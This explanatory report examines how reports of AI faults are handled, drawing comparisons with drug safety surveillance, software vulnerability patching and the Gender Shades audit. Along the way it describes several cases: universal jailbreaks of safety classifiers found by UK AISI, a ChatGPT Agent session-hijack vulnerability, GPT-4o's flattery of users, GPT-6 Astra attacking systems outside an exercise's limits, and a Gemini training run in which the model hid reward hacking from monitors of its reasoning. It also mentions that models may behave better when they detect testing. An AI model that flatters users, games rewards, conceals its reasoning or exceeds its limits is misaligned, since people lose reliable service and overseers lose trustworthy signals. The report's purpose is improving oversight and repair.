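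Findings could also go to a government agency without regulatory powers. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by such agencies, like NASA's scheme for pilots, from those run by regulators. A non-regulatory agency can't order anyone to fix anything, so it would need a way to pass urgent cases to a body that can.

### Mandatory for severe events, voluntary for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues propose a hybrid of these routes. The main AI developers would have to report to the government a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Ordinary users and companies that build on the models could voluntarily report these events and less serious ones.

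Purely voluntary systems miss many events, as the record on underreporting shows. A broad legal duty to report would produce a very large number of minor reports, because companies would report anything doubtful to protect themselves. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose starting with a narrow duty and widening it as the government gains experience. They also suggest regular reviews of what companies must report, and expiry dates that would force legislators to reconsider the rules.

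They would also use existing agencies where possible. Reports of faults in AI-based medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of faults in aviation would go to the existing aviation scheme. To encourage honest reporting, a company that reported promptly would have some protection from penalties unless it had been wilfully negligent. Academics could supply some of the expertise that agencies lack. In a US project called RADAR, academic researchers have investigated drug reactions since 1998, and their findings on cancer drugs and anticoagulants have led to label changes.

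California and New York have adopted something like this hybrid, with a narrow duty for developers and an optional channel for the public. Its main weakness, as their laws show, is that a very narrow duty leaves nearly everything outsiders find to the optional channel, where nobody has to read it. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow start could shift scarce resources from existing harms, such as bias, to more speculative ones.

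A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee prompt reports. The FDA's system for medical devices, one of the models for the hybrid, requires manufacturers to report and lets patients do so, but Everhart and colleagues found about 600,000 late reports in it. An AI version would need someone to check the dates of reports and penalise repeated lateness.

Companies also can't report what they don't notice. If the duty to report begins only when a developer discovers a problem, the developer may have a reason not to look closely. Drug law deals with this by requiring companies to promptly review all the safety information they receive, from any source. An AI law could require developers to do the same with outside findings.

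Finally, the proposal centres on events that have already happened. Gailmard and colleagues include near misses in their account of adverse event reporting, but a test result is neither an event nor a near miss. The hybrid would therefore need a separate rule for evaluators' findings. For example, the rule could require a developer to tell the government about any credible outside finding that its safeguards against catastrophic misuse had failed, even if nobody had exploited the failure.

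For most other findings, it makes sense to tell the developer first and set a date for publication. It would also be useful to send a copy to an independent body at the same time, an idea drawn from the European drug database. That body wouldn't need enough staff to investigate every case. If it only recorded when each report arrived and when the developer replied, researchers could measure AI companies' delays as they have measured drug companies'.

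## How does a developer turn a report into a fix?

A developer that accepts a report still has to find out how common the fault is, what causes it and which repair will do the least damage. AI developers can change the product itself, which gives them more possible repairs than drug regulators have but also more ways to make a mistake.

### From report to diagnosis

In the pharmacist's case, Developer A's triage team had already reproduced the flaw. When the question was part of a story, the chatbot gave an unsafe painkiller dose in 13% of replies, or about 260 times a week.

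Triage staff also have to decide who should make the repair. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government tester, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to extra training for its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs.

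The figure of 260 covers only questions phrased as stories. Staff need to look at a sample of ordinary conversations to find out how often the chatbot gives unsafe doses overall. OpenAI does something similar before it releases a model. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. This tests the new model on questions people really ask. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the method could miss faults that build up over many turns.

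Automatic labels also need checking by hand. Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations about medicines contain an unsafe dose. A labeller that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe conversations would produce 450 correct flags and 995 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-5.5, where one poor test score came from requests to translate text with forbidden content. Its policies allow such translation, so retraining the model to improve that score would have made it worse at a legitimate task.

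The easiest way to look for a cause is to change one part of the system at a time. Staff can run the same questions with and without the system prompt, the memory feature or a classifier, and see when the failure rate changes. Developer B did this and found that its fault appeared only with the health app's instructions. If a fault remains after staff have removed everything except the model, it probably comes from training.

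Faults that come from training are harder to trace. After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the developer scores its answers and adjusts it to produce more high-scoring ones. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning as a particularly effective stage for changing the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make an unwanted trait more common. Methods like these are new, and a developer with an urgent report may have to choose a repair before knowing the cause.

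### The repairs available

The speeds in this table are rough and assume that the developer hosts the model itself.

| Repair | Speed | Who gets it | Main side effects | Closest drug equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Everyone using the hosted version | Loses recent improvements and brings back old faults | Recalling a new formulation and selling the old one |
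| Change the system prompt | Hours | Users of that product, but not of products with their own system prompts | May change unrelated answers | New dosing instructions on the label |
| Add or retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | Everyone whose conversations pass through it | Blocks some harmless requests, adds cost and delay | Restricting who may receive the drug |
| Train the model further | Weeks or longer | Everyone who moves to the new version | May change unrelated behaviour | Changing the drug's composition |
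| Remove a feature | Hours to days | Everyone who used the feature | Takes away its benefits | Withdrawing approval for one use |
| Warn users | Hours | People who read the warning | Leaves the fault in place | A new warning on the label |

A developer can return to an earlier version without knowing what caused the fault. This works only if an earlier version lacked the fault, and every earlier version may have had the painkiller flaw.

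A developer can use the system prompt to instruct the model to check every dose against the usual limit, even in fiction. This instruction has much the same weakness as a drug label, which helps only if the doctor reads and follows it. A model may stop following the instruction in a long conversation, or when a user pushes hard against it.

A classifier doesn't depend on the model behaving correctly. For the painkiller flaw, it would make sense to screen the replies, because the questions look innocent. Classifiers work best on narrow subjects. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built with a US nuclear security agency to look for misuse related to nuclear weapons, and then used on conversations with Claude. A classifier for flattery would be much harder to build, since each reply may look reasonable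 by itself.

Further training is the only repair in the table that changes how the model tends to behave on its own. It can also reach other companies' products once they move to the new version. But training can change other behaviour unintentionally, so staff have to retest the whole model.

Removing a feature makes sense when the feature causes most of the harm. A warning is quick to add but weaker than a drug warning, because most chatbot users have nobody like a doctor or pharmacist to pass it on if they don't read it themselves.

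Withdrawing a drug can leave patients without a treatment that works for them. Users of a withdrawn AI version usually get a similar one the same day, so a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator can. Dai and colleagues give examples that fit this difference. A pattern in vaccine reports leads to more research and public notices. In their imagined reporting system for ChatGPT, a pattern of dangerous flattery leads to a return to the earlier version and a review of the company's tests.

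People who have already downloaded an open-weight model get none of these repairs unless they switch to a corrected version.

Developers can also combine repairs. Developer A might add an instruction to the system prompt on the first day, screen replies for unsafe doses within a week or two, and correct the model itself in the next round of training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these repairs in turn when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. It has described the episode in unusual detail.

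The update combined several changes, including changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal (a score that steers reinforcement learning) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked useful by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

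OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated checks of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of the company's release checks tested for flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to trust the test results over the testers' doubts.

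The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it also used thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do better in a test based on the same kind of ratings.

OpenAI says it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, though Dai and colleagues place the update a few days earlier. Complaints soon spread online. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. Some people ran into the problem in ordinary use, while others deliberately provoked it with absurd or sinister prompts, which Dai and colleagues compare to informal safety testing.

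By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems. The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the full rollback took until the fifth day.

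OpenAI might also have considered switching off memory, because memory made the flattery worse in some cases. But it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general, so this would have taken a useful feature from everyone for an uncertain gain.

OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published late on 29 April, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, the company disclosed the testers' doubts and called the decision to launch "the wrong call". Without that second account, outsiders could have concluded that the company only needed better tests, when it also needed to give more weight to people who had noticed something the tests did not measure.

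OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and unwanted personality traits, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It said it would add checks for flattery, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even small updates and state their known limitations.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short on safety (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). The company is evidently willing to block a release, but we can't tell from this whether the 2025 changes were the reason.

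### Repairs after government testing

Government testers have found a different kind of fault, in the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model. They work with developers by agreement, so their findings go straight to staff who can act on them.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI could, in some circumstances, take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI's testers had at first thought that other protections made both vulnerabilities harmless.

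OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. It was probably able to act this quickly partly because the attack relied in part on ordinary software faults, which engineers can often patch without retraining a model. If a triage team had accepted the testers' first conclusion and rejected the report, a serious fault would have stayed in place.

OpenAI spent months repairing its safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week until after the release of GPT-5 in August. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers needed sophisticated methods to get past the full system, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

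OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers help that attackers would not have. It let them see the reasoning of its monitoring models, switch off some protections and work without being banned. This helped them find faults faster, but it also makes the number they found a poor guide to how easily an outsider could break in.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect Claude. Testers reported weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but it decided that patching one universal jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. When it published this account, it was still using another jailbreak to improve the safeguards.

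Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from the companies that made them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, endorsed both companies' accounts and described the improvements as concrete. Neither company published a list of reported faults with the date of each repair, which would show whether any were left unfixed.

Later tests show that such repairs can be temporary. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

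UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. The security firm Penligent writes, based on OpenAI's safety documentation, that OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks, but that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Repeated testing seems to make attacks harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain requests. But UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

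### How a repair can fail

The most common worry is that a fix will block the reported examples and little else. If Developer A trains its model on the pharmacist's 20 prompts, the model may learn to be careful with those stories but still give unsafe doses in a play, a song or a Spanish translation. Attackers can get around the fix by rewording a blocked prompt, and ordinary users may do the same by accident.

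A broader repair can cause needless refusals. Suppose people ask Developer A's chatbot 500,000 harmless questions about medicines each week. A classifier that wrongly blocked 1% of them would block 5,000 harmless questions a week to prevent at most 260 unsafe answers. Some of those questions might come from carers who would then have to guess a safe dose. Google's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* therefore measured both how often a model gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful.

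A fix can also be lost when the developer replaces the model. An instruction written for one version may have less effect on the next, and a new round of training may undo an earlier correction. Even when no fix is lost, a newer model can be worse on a known problem. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to attack systems outside the limits of an exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The testers had turned off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether the protected product would have blocked these attempts.

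A repair that hides the symptom is the hardest failure to notice. Google found the clearest example while analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. The example involved no outside report and no deliberate repair.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In Google's run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

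| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

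A developer could make the same mistake when it repairs a reported fault. Suppose Developer A uses a program that searches the model's replies for numbers above the safe dose, and then trains the model until the program finds none. The model might learn to give safe doses, or it might learn to describe unsafe ones without numbers, such as "take a handful", which the program would miss.

### Checking that a repair works

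The best protection against a fix that is too narrow is to test it on cases that the people making it have never seen. Whoever found the problem can withhold some cases, as Transluce reserves the right to do, or a separate team can write new ones.

Suppose Developer A has trained its model on the pharmacist's 20 prompts. Staff run each prompt 50 times on the old and new versions. A second team writes 200 new prompts that hide a request for a dose in fiction, with different drugs, characters and languages, and runs each one five times.

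| Test questions | Unsafe replies before the repair | Unsafe replies after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 reported prompts | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) | 97% |
| 200 withheld questions | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 33% |

The repair has almost eliminated the fault on the reported prompts but removed only a third of it on the withheld questions. If people ask 2,000 questions of this kind a week, staff relying on the reported prompts would expect about 8 unsafe answers. If the withheld questions are closer to what people ask, the true number is about 160.

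Asking 200 different questions five times each is better than asking 20 questions 50 times. Both produce 1,000 replies, but repeating the same 20 questions mostly reveals more about those 20. Even if a test produces no unsafe doses in 200 independent replies, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 30 unsafe answers a week.

Once the repair team has seen which withheld questions the model failed, it can adjust the model to pass them, so the next check needs fresh questions.

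The original finder should also retest the repair, because she knows how she found the fault and has no stake in declaring it fixed. She should test the product the way ordinary people use it. Retesting Developer B's model without the health app, for example, would prove little. The GPT-5.5 case shows why she needs access to the final version, with all its settings, and enough time to test it before the developer closes the report.

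Staff also need to check related behaviour. For the painkiller flaw, they could ask harmless questions about medicines to find needless refusals, ask about other drugs to find the same fault, and ask for ordinary stories to check that the model can still write them. It helps to set the passing marks before seeing the results. Developer A might decide to release the repair only if the model gives unsafe doses on fewer than 1% of withheld questions and refusals of harmless questions rise by no more than half a percentage point. The repair in the table would fail the first test, so staff would have to broaden it, perhaps by training on many more kinds of fiction or by screening replies for unsafe doses.

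When a repair passes, the developer can turn the questions into a *regression test*, which staff run on every later version before release. Software engineers have long done this to stop old bugs from coming back. A regression test for an AI model needs more upkeep, because the questions may leak into training data and the model may learn the answers. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better than usual. Adding new questions from recent conversations makes both problems less likely.

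Even a good set of tests can miss problems that appear in real use, so the developer should release the repair to a small share of users first. If 5% of users receive the repaired version, they will ask about 100 story questions about painkillers in a week. At the 8% failure rate in the table, staff would expect about eight unsafe answers, enough to notice that the repair was inadequate. To find them, staff would have to check the doses in the replies. They could easily miss all of them if they looked only at thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI partly relied on with GPT-4o.

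## Do reports lead to corrective action?

To judge a reporting channel, researchers need to know what happened to every report it received, including those that nobody acted on. One successful fix shows only that one report reached the right people. Drug researchers have studied these outcomes for decades. The evidence on AI consists of one well-known audit of facial analysis software and some scattered later work.

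### Four kinds of evidence

People who say that a reporting system works can mean quite different things.

| Evidence | Example: the painkiller flaw | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | Developer A changed its model | Whether the report had anything to do with the change |
| Time taken | The change came 20 days after the report | Whether the developer could have acted sooner |
| Action caused by the report | Without the pharmacist, Developer A would have made the change later or never | Whether the change helped anyone |
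| Harm reduced | Fewer people take an unsafe dose | Whether the repair or something else was responsible |

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A developer might respond within a day to a report about a fault it was already fixing, or a report might cause a change that makes users worse off.

### What follows a drug signal

The FDA acts on most of the signals it publishes. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed all 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from FAERS and listed between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action. The action almost always included a label change (319 signals), and 59 signals led to a public safety communication.

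The figure of 78% leaves out the 190 signals that were still open. If we include them, the FDA had acted on 53% of the signals, and the final share could be from 53% to 85%. The 78% figure also doesn't measure how often individual reports led to action. FDA staff picked out these signals, a median of 48 a year, from a very large number of reports, most of which never became part of a signal.

*Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety* (Mintzes and Fuller, 2022) explains that researchers could do this study only because a 2007 law requires the FDA to publish new signals every quarter. The FDA lists a signal before deciding what to do about it, so the record also includes signals that led to no action.

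Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether other research supported the FDA's decisions. They looked at the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, of which the FDA had resolved 76, and found relevant published studies for 57. At least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those 57 cases (30%). Sentinel, the FDA's programme for studying drug safety in health records and insurance claims, had published relevant assessments for four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

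The other decisions may still have been right. About 70% of the publications were case reports or case series, which can rarely confirm a link, and the FDA may have had evidence that it didn't publish. But outsiders often can't tell whether an action rested on strong evidence.

To find out whether reports cause action, researchers need to see what decision-makers relied on. For *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010* (2013), Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues read the FDA's internal files on 371 drugs whose labels had changed for safety reasons in 2010. Spontaneous reports contributed to 52% of the changes, counted by safety issue. Manufacturers initiated 58% of the changes and the FDA 42%.

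This is better evidence that reports led to changes than the order of events is, but "contributed" is a weak test because a clinical trial might have led to the same change without any reports. Reports seem to matter most for rare and severe reactions. FDA staff reviewed label changes about two such skin reactions, toxic epidermal necrolysis and the related Stevens-Johnson syndrome. They found that case reports were the main source of evidence, and said that well-documented ones may be enough to justify action on events this rare.

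### How long action takes

Withdrawing a drug often takes years after the first report of harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for the first published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs the gap was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

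Over time, the first report of a reaction came sooner after a drug's launch, but the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960. This is discouraging because the review's method should make delays look shorter for newer drugs even if regulators had not changed. A drug launched in 2004 could appear in the review only if it was withdrawn within about ten years, while one launched in 1964 had 50 years.

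Some of this delay was unavoidable. Onakpoya and colleagues identified each first report with hindsight, and at the time a single case may have looked like a coincidence. Regulators seem to rely less on such cases than they used to. Among drugs that were later withdrawn, case reports were the best available evidence for withdrawing 85% of those launched in the 1950s, but 35% (9 of 26) of those launched from 2000 to 2008.

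Countries also responded differently. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. This suggests that published reports alone don't determine whether a regulator acts, although some of the products may not have been sold in many countries. The review can't show how often a report leads to a withdrawal, because it left out all drugs that stayed on the market after someone reported a reaction.

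The same 2007 law that required the FDA to publish signals also gave it more power to monitor drugs after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined whether safety actions came sooner after the law. The study followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and safety communications.

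| | Approved before the law took effect | Approved after it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with a safety action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to first action, among those drugs | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

After adjusting for differences between the drugs, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to first action. Among drugs that had an action within five years, the first action did come sooner. The lower share of drugs with an action could mean that newer drugs were safer or that the FDA was missing more problems, or it could be due to chance. Readers would face the same uncertainty if an AI company reported fewer fixes this year than last.

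### Whether warnings change prescribing or reduce harm

Most drug safety actions are warnings, so they work only if doctors or patients change what they do. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, studied 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each advisory, they used prescribing over the previous two years to predict how much of the drug doctors would prescribe, and compared the prediction with actual prescribing over the 11 months after the month of the advisory. They then subtracted the change in a country that had not issued the advisory or, if no country was suitable, the change in an earlier period.

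Prescribing was on average 5.8% lower than expected after the 20 advisories that did not concern doses (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). The four advisories about doses had no clear effect, though four is too few to rule one out. Telling doctors explicitly to consider the risk when prescribing did not make a significant difference.

Some research has found larger effects. Morrow and colleagues cite a review of British warnings in which prescribing changed by 34% when regulators restricted a drug's use, and by 11% when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. Study methods may explain part of the difference. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that many evaluations compare prescribing before and after a warning without allowing for existing trends. If prescribing was already falling, this makes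 the warning look more effective than it was. Studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

A fall in prescribing doesn't prove that fewer patients came to harm. Patients might switch to a more dangerous drug or go without treatment. Doctors might also respond to a warning by monitoring patients more closely, which would reduce harm without changing the number of prescriptions. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019) reviewed the research for the FDA and concluded that the effect of label changes on adverse events, and on what doctors and patients do, is often unclear.

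Some warnings may have made people worse off. Varenicline helps smokers quit, and the FDA warned in the late 2000s that it might cause serious psychiatric effects. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that prescribing then fell in the US health system for veterans, and that use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the veterans' system's own guidance or national trends. In 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in these psychiatric effects, the FDA removed its boxed warning. Some smokers may have missed a chance to quit because of a risk smaller than doctors had feared.

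A more serious example is the FDA's warnings, from 2003, that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. The FDA hoped that doctors would monitor young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) found 34 studies of what followed, 11 of them rigorous enough to include. Only one measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, and deaths from suicide then rose markedly. These trends can't prove that the warnings caused the deaths, but anyone who only counted regulatory actions would have recorded the warnings as successes.

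An AI company could make a similar mistake by having its model refuse to discuss suicide at all after a report about self-harm. Complaints might stop, but people in distress would lose a source of help.

### RADAR: outside investigators in drug safety

RADAR (Research on Adverse Drug Events and Reports), an academic project based at Northwestern University, shows what outsiders can contribute. Its investigators include doctors, pharmacists, statisticians and lawyers, and the US National Institutes of Health funded it for a decade. An investigation usually begins when a clinician notices something unexpected. The team then looks for similar cases in hospitals, clinical trials, company files and FDA data, and judges how likely it is that the drug caused them.

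*Results from the First Decade of Research* (McKoy, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) counts 43 serious reactions that RADAR investigated, most with fewer than 100 cases. RADAR's case records were more complete than the FDA's. For two drugs that prevent blood clots, they contained 90% of the expected details of patients' histories and examinations, compared with 45% in the reports sent to the FDA. Some clinicians reported cases to RADAR but not to the FDA or the manufacturer. RADAR removed patients' identities and passed these cases on.

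It is harder to say how many warnings RADAR caused. The paper is inconsistent about the number of warnings, with 17 reactions with label warnings and 14 with letters to health professionals in its summary, but 14 and nine in its main text. About half of RADAR's papers appeared within two years after the manufacturer had issued a letter or changed the label, so those papers can't have prompted those actions, although the team's earlier work might have.

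The timing of warnings relative to RADAR's work varied a lot between drugs. RADAR began work on ticlopidine, which can cause a dangerous clotting disorder, in 1998. A warning letter followed that year and a boxed warning in 1999. RADAR began work on the same disorder with clopidogrel in 1999, but the label warning came only in 2006. For lung injury with the cancer drug gemcitabine, the warning came in 2003, three years before RADAR began work on it.

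The thalidomide case has the clearest link between finding and action. Doctors had begun using the drug to treat cancer, and a RADAR investigator reported a high rate of blood clots when patients took it with certain other medicines. A RADAR poster prompted Connecticut's attorney general to petition the FDA in 2005. A year later the FDA accepted four of the petition's six requests, including one for a boxed warning about clots. McKoy and colleagues can trace the finding through the petition to the warning, which is much stronger evidence that the finding led to the warning than timing alone.

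RADAR also investigated a reported danger of giving adults the antibiotic ceftriaxone with calcium, and concluded that the danger probably did not exist. The investigation was useful even though it led to no new warning, but it would not count if a system were judged only by its number of corrective actions.

### Whether publication speeds up software fixes

Software security has the most direct evidence that disclosure makes companies act sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability information. It found that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose almost two and a half times once the flaw became public.

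Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret. Vendors would then patch half of such flaws within about 34 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 5%, they would patch half within about 14 days.

The researchers also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and that open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors. Flaws weren't published at random, so some of the difference in patching speed between published and unpublished flaws could come from the flaws themselves. For example, a flaw that attackers are already using is more likely to become public and also more urgent to fix. Faster patching doesn't prove that fewer people were attacked, either, because publication also informs attackers and a patch protects only those who install it.

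Google's security team Project Zero has published figures on how many of the flaws it reported were fixed and how many weren't, which AI developers don't do. It reported 376 flaws to software vendors under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. By early 2022, vendors had fixed 351 (93%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. In 2021 they took 52 days on average to fix a flaw. These figures can't show how much the deadline helped, because there was no comparison group without one.

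### The facial analysis audit

The best-known study of how companies respond to an outside finding about AI concerns *Gender Shades*, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in early 2018. They tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with any other group.

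In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the results.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
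| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The retest was also a useful check on the companies' own claims. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, based on a similar set of photographs that it had put together itself. The retest used the original photographs and found an error rate of 17%.

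These results are good evidence that the companies acted fairly quickly, but weaker evidence that they acted because they were named. The most serious gap is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't compare their progress with that of the named companies. Their products might have improved just as much over the same period from a worse starting point.

The comparison also covers only five companies, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. Microsoft and Megvii may have had better engineers or more varied training data, or they may already have planned an update. IBM's 17% isn't far below Kairos's 22.5%, so most of the gap between the groups comes from Microsoft and Megvii.

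The biggest improvements were for the group that the audit had highlighted, which strongly supports Raji and Buolamwini's case because a company responding to the audit would work on that group first. But that group also had the highest error rates and therefore the most room to improve, so a general upgrade could have produced a similar pattern. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have improved their results on those more than on others.

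The study did not measure harm. A more accurate product might treat darker-skinned women more fairly, or might encourage the police to use facial analysis more widely. When the 2019 paper named Amazon, the company disputed the method and said the auditors had not used the latest version of its product.

A stronger study would test every company at the start, then tell the companies their results one at a time, in random order, some months apart. If each company improved soon after hearing its results and not before, the audit would be the likely cause. But the researchers would have to delay telling some companies about known faults, which would be hard to justify if the faults were serious.

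### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most recent research on AI reporting examines companies' policies rather than what they do with reports. In 2025 Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Companies generally accepted reports about unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks and false answers. If a company has no channel or excludes the flaw in question, a report is unlikely to lead to a fix unless the finder publishes it or knows someone there.

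A good policy doesn't guarantee a good response, and the FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues did not record how many reports led to a fix. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use their models and what effects this has.

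Outsiders may learn little even when a company says it has acted, as a test of chatbots before the US midterm elections shows. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published by NPR in November 2026, reported on a test of seven chatbots arranged by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

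Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Nobody appears to have published a retest, so outsiders can't tell how much the answers improved, or whether voters got the better ones in time. A retest would be harder now because many of the right answers depended on election dates and deadlines that have passed. Testers could write matching questions for the next election, but Copilot will probably have changed by then for other reasons.

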